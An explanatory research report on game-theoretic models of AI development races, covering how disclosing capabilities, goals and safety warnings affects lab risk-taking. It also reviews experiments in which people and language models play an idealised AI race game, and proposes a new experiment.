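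Bostrom is more confident about openness on safety techniques, which he calls "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. In the earlier examples, however, teaching safety to a clumsy lab that is behind could raise the risk. His advice fits better when publication improves everyone's methods. In the same race without luck, raising both labs' safety competence from 0.5 to 1 lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.60.

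Outsiders would probably improve a leader's safety methods too. A lab gets frequent, fairly objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so Bostrom thinks optimism can distort the lab's view of safety more easily than its view of capability. Outsiders may correct that bias, and they gain less from making the system faster.

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose parameters anyone can download, proposes several tiers of release, with access depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A tier's effect on the race would also depend on how much it helps the nearest rival, which is a separate question from how dangerous the model is in public hands.

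### Showing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) argue that this depends on how much luck affects the result.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the 2013 payoffs but use the contest with luck described earlier. When its decisiveness (m) is low, nobody knows which approach will work, so a little extra effort hardly changes the odds of winning. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast the remaining time to a bomb. They take this as a sign that the race had become more decisive, and note that American spending shifted from safety towards performance.

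Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Actors who learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut won't change who wins, while those who learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is strongest when m is high, since the smallest advantage then decides the race. As luck becomes more important, close rivals become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that actors are slower to become more careful under private information, because nobody learns that the race is already lost or won. They conclude that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races.

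Their main graph uses a highest possible capability (µ) of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and the two risks cross at an m of 6. The table gives points calculated for this report with the same µ and enmity. The fourth column uses their published formula for private information, and the last column gives a numerical solution of the same model without that formula.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Public | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly |
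|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| No luck | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last two columns should agree, but they do so only when there is no luck. The published formula appears to be wrong for races with luck. Suppose µ is almost zero, so that all actors are about equally capable. An actor that knows its own capability then also knows its rival's, so private and public information should lead to the same choices. But when m is 6 and enmity is 0.9, the published formulas give a safety level of 0.25 under private information and 0.37 under public information.

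The formula's mistake seems to be that it adds luck to each rival's capability, as though the rival knew its luck when it chose its safety level. In the model as described, luck arrives after both have chosen. When the model is solved with that timing, private information is safer than public information at every m in the table, except in the race without luck, where they tie. So luck doesn't reverse the original result in the setting of the paper's own graph.

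Public information can still be safer in other settings. In the earlier two-team race without luck, with µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk was 0.42 under public information and 0.56 under private information. The case for publishing capabilities is therefore better when rivals don't mind losing very much, and luck alone probably doesn't make it a good one. The table also supports two of the other findings, that ignorance is the safest condition and that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

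### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. In the space race, the gap was small and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made it public. President Eisenhower had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, but he sped it up after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival raced to match it.

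The missile race of the same period is their example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded with a rapid build-up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

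Their fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries known to be far behind, such as Argentina and Brazil, have mostly chosen peaceful nuclear technology over a race they would lose.

These four cases make the mechanisms believable, but they can't test the model because they were picked to illustrate it. The missile race is also an odd example of private information, because the Soviet Union lied rather than staying silent, and the Americans believed the lie. Honest disclosure would have shown the Americans that they had nothing to catch up with.

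### When the loser's safety counts too

In a real race, the loser may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average:

overall safety = γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

where γ runs from 1, when only the winner matters, down to 0.5, when both count equally. They find that the risk rises as γ falls, whatever the actors know.

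The no-information race shows one reason. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and γ is 0.5. If an actor adds a precaution and wins, only half of the precaution's effect goes towards making its own victory safer. If it loses, the precaution makes its rival's victory safer, but the actor values that victory only a tenth as much as its own. Precautions are therefore worth 55% of what they were when γ was 1, but they slow the actor down just as much.

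With µ = 1.44 and a decisiveness of 5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.46. With a decisiveness of 10, it goes from 0.11 to 0.51. (These are calculated from their formula for the no-information race, which doesn't have the problem described above.)

Another reason applies when actors know their capabilities. The loser is usually the less capable, and therefore less careful, actor, so giving its choices more weight lowers the average level of care.

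In a weakest-link race, either actor can cause a disaster. This lowered the risk in some of the earlier examples with luck, because a careless actor could ruin everything even by losing. But when safety depends on the average of the actors' precautions, each actor is tempted to rely on the other's. Openness about capability doesn't remove this temptation, so the more damage losers can do, the more the actors need rules that bind all of them.

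### What a warning gives away

A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own system may want to warn the people who could defend against it, but its competitors will hear the warning too. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) asks what those competitors will conclude from it.

In the model, the warning contains proof of the danger but no information about the lab's progress. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can still infer that the lab is more likely to be advanced. This makes catching up look more valuable to the rival, even though the proof gives it a reason to be cautious.

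In Ding's numerical example, 20% of safety evaluations find a danger. Of the labs with such a finding, 70% have reached an advanced stage, compared with 10% of the others. If the lab is advanced, the rival gains 10 by accelerating its own research, and otherwise it gains nothing. Accelerating costs it 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, accelerating therefore pays if

10 × (chance that the lab is advanced) > 6

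or, in other words, if the rival thinks the lab is more than 60% likely to be advanced.

The lab gains 4 from issuing a warning, partly because defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab, and partly because it receives a subsidy. Preparing the warning reduces its payoff by between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. If the rival then accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced lab loses 1.

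If the rival never accelerated, all labs with a cost below 4 would issue warnings. Advanced labs would issue 70% of them, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced labs would warn only if their cost was below 1, and other labs only if theirs was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, too few to make accelerating worthwhile.

In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. An advanced lab with a dangerous finding issues a warning if its cost is below 2.18, and a less advanced lab does so if its cost is below 3.39. As a result, 18% of advanced labs with such a finding issue a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced labs. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, which makes the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. If a warning would cost 3 to prepare, a less advanced lab would issue it but an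 advanced lab would not, even with the same evidence of danger.

In general, if b is what the lab gets from warning, the rival accelerates with probability b/b*, up to a maximum of 1, where

b* = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

K_H is what an advanced lab loses if its rival accelerates, and K_L is what a less advanced lab loses. Among labs with a dangerous finding, q is the share that are advanced, and u is the value of q at which the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not. If q is no larger than u, a warning never makes the rival accelerate. Here b* = 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 2/0.1 = 6.6, and 4/6.6 is about 61%.

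All this assumes the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lab's lead were too large to close, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. An advanced lab would then have an extra reason to publish.

### Paying labs to warn

A government might reward labs for warnings with money, good publicity or legal protection. The next table varies only the size of this reward. The accident figures use Ding's assumptions that a warning cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points and that acceleration raises it by four when the danger is real.

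| Reward | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate | Change in overall accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

(The percentages of labs are shares of those with a dangerous finding.)

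Larger rewards for warning lead labs to warn more often, but they also make the rival more likely to accelerate after each warning. If the rival didn't become more likely to accelerate, the reward would lead so many advanced labs to warn that accelerating would become clearly worthwhile. Until the rival accelerates after every warning, doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each provokes acceleration, quadrupling the number of accelerations.

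An official who looked only at the published warnings could miss this, because in each of the first three rows every warning is true and 60% come from advanced labs. Ding points out that this share stays exactly constant only when there is a single rival whose cost of accelerating is known. If rivals' costs vary, the share rises somewhat with the reward.

The numbers in this example are invented, so only the pattern matters. The best reward is 1.725, and with a reward above 4.2, warnings do more harm than good. The changes are small compared with the overall accident risk of 3.6% because most evaluations find nothing dangerous and most labs that do find something keep quiet.

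In Ding's model, warnings always lower the accident risk when labs get no reward for giving them. A lab that warns pays for the warning and bears the loss if its rival catches up, but it also suffers from accidents. It therefore warns only if the warning prevents more accident risk than the extra racing creates. Such warnings may be rare, however. When labs gain as little from warning as in the first row, there is another equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone would take a warning as a sure sign of progress.

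The guarantee fails if a lab gains something else from speaking, such as good publicity or customers whom the warning persuades that the product is powerful. It also fails if the warning protects the lab's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

Compulsory publication removes labs' freedom to withhold findings, and that freedom protects the public here. If the law made every lab publish its dangerous findings, 70% of the reports would come from advanced labs and the rival would accelerate after every one. By our calculation, this would raise the accident risk by 0.20 percentage points. If the same reports reached all the same defenders but no rivals, they would lower the risk by 0.60 points.

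### Telling only the defenders

Ding also lets labs make a confidential report instead of issuing a public warning or staying silent. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and cuts the accident risk by two percentage points rather than three, but the rival never sees it. The reward for reporting stays at 3.25, whether the report is public or confidential.

A public warning is now worth only 0.25 more to the lab than a confidential one. If the rival accelerated after more than one public warning in 12, an advanced lab would expect to lose more than 0.25 by going public, and all advanced labs would report in confidence. The rival would then have no reason to accelerate, so in equilibrium it does so after 8% of public warnings, down from 61%.

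About a third of the advanced labs that report now do so in confidence, while the less advanced ones all report publicly. Public warnings are still a sign of progress, because 60% of them come from advanced labs. The lower risk of pursuit also persuades advanced labs that would have kept quiet to warn publicly. The overall accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times the reduction from public warnings alone.

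Having both channels is also better than having only the narrower, confidential one, which by the same arithmetic would lower the risk by 0.125 points. The main difficulty is keeping the reports secret, because the defenders of widely used software include large technology companies, some of which also build advanced AI.

### The Mythos Preview warning

Ding opens with a real case. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to find and fix such flaws. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) described the restricted release as a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models.

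OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding takes the remark as an example of how a competitor can read a safety warning as an advertisement for a technical advance. Shortly after the disclosure, OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity.

This may not be the pursuit in the model, because OpenAI had been running the programme since February and nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic's announcement changed its plans. Wider access for defenders is also different from faster research. Ding says that identifying pursuit would require comparing what a rival did with the schedule it already had.

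Anthropic also published summaries of the model's test results with the warning. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised a "fundamentally new model class" with leading abilities in coding, complex reasoning and security. A rival had this direct information about capability and didn't need to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger, so its reaction couldn't show how much a warning alone reveals.

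Glasswing was also not a confidential channel in Ding's sense. Its announced partners included Google, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier, as well as Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not publish the details of unpatched flaws, which protected users from attackers but did little to hide its progress from competitors.

The model's most interesting prediction is that advanced labs warn less often. One public disclosure can't test this, because the prediction is about warnings that were never issued. Ding suggests that an oversight body keep a confidential log of all labs' evaluations and compare it with what the labs publish.

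There is better evidence that labs react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. As Ding says, that episode shows a lab responding to competition, but it didn't involve a safety warning.

### Revealing caution and goals

In all these models, an actor may hide its capability or progress, but its rivals mostly know what it wants. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy that would lose less. They don't examine what happens when a state reveals how much it would lose.

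The examples below are extensions worked out for this report. They suggest that it matters a good deal whose values are revealed. They start with the race without luck and a gap of 0.2, in which the laggard sees the leader's safety level before responding.

Suppose the leader has an enmity of 0.9 and knows only that the laggard's is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.67, which wins only if the laggard's enmity is 0.3. If it is 0.9, the laggard overtakes the leader with a safety level of just under 0.47. The average risk is 0.43. If the leader knew the laggard's enmity, it would still choose 0.67 against an enmity of 0.3 but only 0.22 against 0.9, and the average risk would rise to 0.56.

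The result changes if the laggard is 80% likely to be bitter. A leader that doesn't know the laggard's enmity then chooses a safety level of 0.22 to be sure of winning, so the risk of disaster is 0.78. Revealing the laggard's enmity lowers the average risk to 0.69, because the leader can choose more safety when the laggard is mild. The laggard's caution works the same way, because its behavior depends only on the ratio of its enmity to its fear of disaster.

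Openness about the leader's goals looks better. Suppose the laggard's enmity is 0.3 if the leader would share the benefits of the technology and 0.9 if it would keep them. A laggard that thinks these are equally likely has an enmity of 0.6, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.33, and the risk is 0.67. Revealing the leader's plan lowers the average risk to 0.56, because a reassured laggard lets the leader be much safer, while an alarmed one makes it only a little less safe. This supports Bostrom's view that openness about goals is generally welcome, though revealing bad goals makes that race more dangerous.

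Revealing whether a country would hold back if its rival did also helps in the trust dilemma from the last section, where even a willing country holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If 60% of countries are willing, none of them hold back, because each is only 60% sure that its rival is willing. If each could prove whether it was willing, both would hold back in 36% of pairs. If 70% were willing, both would hold back in 49% of pairs with or without proof, but proof would keep willing countries from holding back alone.

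A lab may also be more open about danger when its competitors can show that they are careful. In Ding's example, a rival that would lose 25% more in an accident would never accelerate after a warning. If the lab knew this, it would warn whenever its cost was below 4, and the accident risk would fall by 0.20 percentage points rather than 0.024.

But every laggard in the first example wants the leader to think it is mild. A mild laggard wants this because the leader then takes more precautions, and a bitter one wants it because a careful leader is easier to overtake. So saying "we are cautious" proves nothing in that example. Such claims can be credible when actors want different things from them, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Otherwise, actors need evidence a reckless actor couldn't easily copy, such as outside inspections or a deposit they could lose.

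We don't yet know what actors would reveal if rivals could see neither their capability nor their values. Each action could then have several explanations. A lab may delay a release because it is careful or because it has run into technical trouble. A rival that mistakes trouble for caution may slow down, while one that sees weakness may speed up. When a lab reports a danger, that could likewise be a sign of conscience, progress or marketing. Until someone models these signals together, the results on openness will be of limited use for understanding rivals whose values are in doubt.

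## Do people and AI agents behave as the models predict?

Most of the models assume that actors work out what is best for them. Two studies from 2026 tested this with a simple AI race game. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play it for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues then gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

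### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

Pairs of strangers played as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the company in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

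The winner also risked losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner that always did, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of participants. The loser faced no such risk.

When the maximum risk is 60%, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points, and two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 27. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds, at a risk of under 7%, because a tiny lead is enough to win, as in the earlier races without luck.

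Before the race, participants picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. This is a standard measure of **risk preference**, or how willing someone is to gamble.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's risk preference would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

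From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%, a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report, runs from 5 percentage points less Unsafe play at the higher risk to 6 points more, so a large effect is unlikely.

When the maximum was 10%, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more often. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this condition after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two conditions. Once they controlled for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

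An evolutionary model of this game, in which players copy successful strategies, predicts a much stronger response to risk than the real choices show. At its main settings, it predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Its predictions come close to the real choices only when success has little influence on which strategies spread.

The gambles people picked didn't predict their choices in the race either. Each step towards a riskier gamble was associated with 4% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (95% interval from 10% lower to 2% higher).

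### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way are less reliable, because a search through enough possibilities will turn up some coincidences.

The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (95% interval 1.3 to 2.7). The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, gives a ratio of only 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from two reckless people being paired. But this analysis may also understate copying, because each pair's recklessness is estimated from the same choices used to measure copying.

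The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.34 (1.00 to 1.80). This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, being ahead or behind made no clear difference.

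Position is also hard to separate from recklessness in this game, because choosing Unsafe puts a player in front. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the theory that capable actors gamble when they are behind.

The study suggests that people's choices depended more on what their rivals did than on their own taste for risk. But it can't show that competitive position matters more than values, because the researchers didn't assign either one.

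### Why a gamble is a poor measure of caution

One problem is that people's answers to such tasks are inconsistent. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference. It estimates that only 25% of the variation in choices in gambles and similar tasks reflects real differences between people, compared with 61% for answers to questions about their willingness to take risks. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* gave 198 people four common tasks and found that their risk preferences were consistent in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks.

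Such a noisy measure can hide a real link. Pham and colleagues put the correlation between gamble choice and Unsafe play at −0.015. If the gamble task is as unreliable as the average in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.18. (This range is calculated here.)

Even a perfect measure of risk preference wouldn't capture caution about a shared disaster. A timid player can avoid all risk in this game by losing, but losing an AI race to a careless rival doesn't protect the loser from a disaster the rival causes. Someone who is very afraid of disaster might therefore race harder. Someone else might be willing to gamble with their own money but refuse to endanger other people.

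People do respond to risk in some games where the disaster is shared. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021), 286 people played one round a day for 28 days in groups of six. Each person received 100 points a day, and the group had to contribute 300 in total or risk losing all the points its members had left. The chance of loss was 60% or 90%, as in two of the AI race conditions. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% at the higher one. This game differs from the AI race game in many ways, and its players weren't trying to beat each other, but the result shows that these two levels of risk can produce different behaviour.

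People's expectations of others predicted their contributions much better than their traits did. Their beliefs about what others would give, and about what others thought people should give, explained 22% of the variation in contributions. Adding their own views about the right amount to give raised this to 31%. Risk preference, personality, age, politics and other characteristics together added only 4 percentage points.

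### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared people with seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 56% for people and ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

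The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
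| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Safe more often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never choosing it at the highest. This makes sense for a player facing a copy of itself, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two Safe players when the maximum risk is 10% (61 points instead of 59), but only 7 points when it is 90%.

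Pham and colleagues also used a program to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fitted one of two. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of sequences fitted one of three patterns. GPT-5.4-nano was less uniform, and about half of its sequences fitted no common pattern.

This comparison favours people because it sets 340 individuals against 60 sequences from each model. One person playing 60 times might also look repetitive. The models differ considerably from one another, so a race between different models could be quite varied.

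Only the two small OpenAI models played games with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed a steady effect of group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race.

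Pham and colleagues' instructions to the models described the company's executive in one of six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes an AI agent's instructions can therefore largely decide how cautious it is, at least in this game.

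### What if rivals use the same AI?

Rival companies or governments might become more alike if they let AI systems advise them or act for them, depending partly on whether they use the same model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination, but their rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation.

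Differences between rivals could therefore come to reflect differences between their AI suppliers, which can change quickly. Over several model generations, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models. The race models treat an actor's type as fixed, but an actor that relied on such a system might change type with a software update. Its rivals could then learn less from its past behaviour.

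A model's cooperation in one game is also a poor predictor of its caution in another. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's study but the least reckless in the AI race. This may be partly because the choices in the race were labelled Safe and Unsafe, while Affonso used neutral letters.

Some researchers worry that all language models are converging on similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes a well-known study that made this claim, partly because that study had no human answers for comparison.

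*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when many players follow a few AI advisers, each designed to help its own clients do well on average. A shared adviser changes the outcome only if it guides players on more than one side of the same game. In one example, two players lose 2 each if they both cooperate and 4 each if they both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5. An adviser with 90% of the players on each side tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. A smaller adviser with the other 10% tells its clients to defect. The larger adviser's clients lose 2.3 on average, while the smaller adviser's clients lose 0.4.

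Two AI companies that each consult their own model would thus be in the same race as before. If both consulted a shared adviser whose goal was to improve their combined results, it could recommend that both slow down. But a company that hated losing might then switch to an adviser that served only its own interests.

A shared model might instead serve each client separately. Rivals would then judge the situation similarly and find each other easier to predict, as the standard race model assumes, but could still have different goals. Predictability might make cooperation easier. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), ChatGPT's opening move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly varied between conditions. When partners could communicate throughout, both cooperated 83% of the time if one was ChatGPT and 69% of the time if both were people, though something other than predictability may explain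 the difference.

AI advisers might also overlook differences between their clients. In the wargames of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), older models simulated teams of human players, and the models' choices did not differ significantly with the players' profession, age or gender. The instructions about risk in Pham and colleagues' study were much more direct than these player descriptions.

### An experiment that would test the models

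A better test would assign capability and caution separately and make the disaster shared. The design proposed here uses the earlier race with luck (m = 6), in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

Researchers pair strangers and toss a coin to decide which of them gets a capability 0.2 higher than the other's. Each player chooses a safety level, and a computer randomly picks the winner and then randomly determines whether there is a disaster. The winner gets £5 and the loser 50p unless there is a disaster, in which case neither gets anything from the race.

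Both players also start with £10. Another coin toss for each player decides whether a disaster takes this money too. Players who could lose it have a reason to be careful, and the others can be reckless without risking it. In the earlier terms, everyone has an enmity of 0.9, while the disaster loss is 2 for careful players and 0 for reckless ones. This would show how people respond when they or their rivals have more to lose, but not how much real developers fear a disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* used a similar method, giving players random starting sums between €20 and €60 in a game about a shared climate disaster.

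The researchers then vary what players know. Some learn their rival's capability, some learn whether the rival could lose the £10, some learn both and some learn neither. Before choosing, everyone guesses the rival's safety level and earns a little extra for a good guess. The guesses would help separate mistaken beliefs about the rival from differences in caution. Each player runs several races, each against a new rival.

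AI agents could play the same race against copies of themselves and against other models. The choices should have neutral names, and every model should first pass a test on the rules and on keeping track of the game.

When players know everything about each other, the theory predicts a 50% risk of disaster if a careful player leads a reckless one, but 24% if the reckless player leads. If people behaved exactly as predicted, an experiment with about 55 pairs in each arrangement would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If people mainly follow what they expect their rivals to do, their guesses about their rivals should predict their choices better than their randomly assigned level of caution does, and it should matter less whether the careful or the reckless player is ahead.
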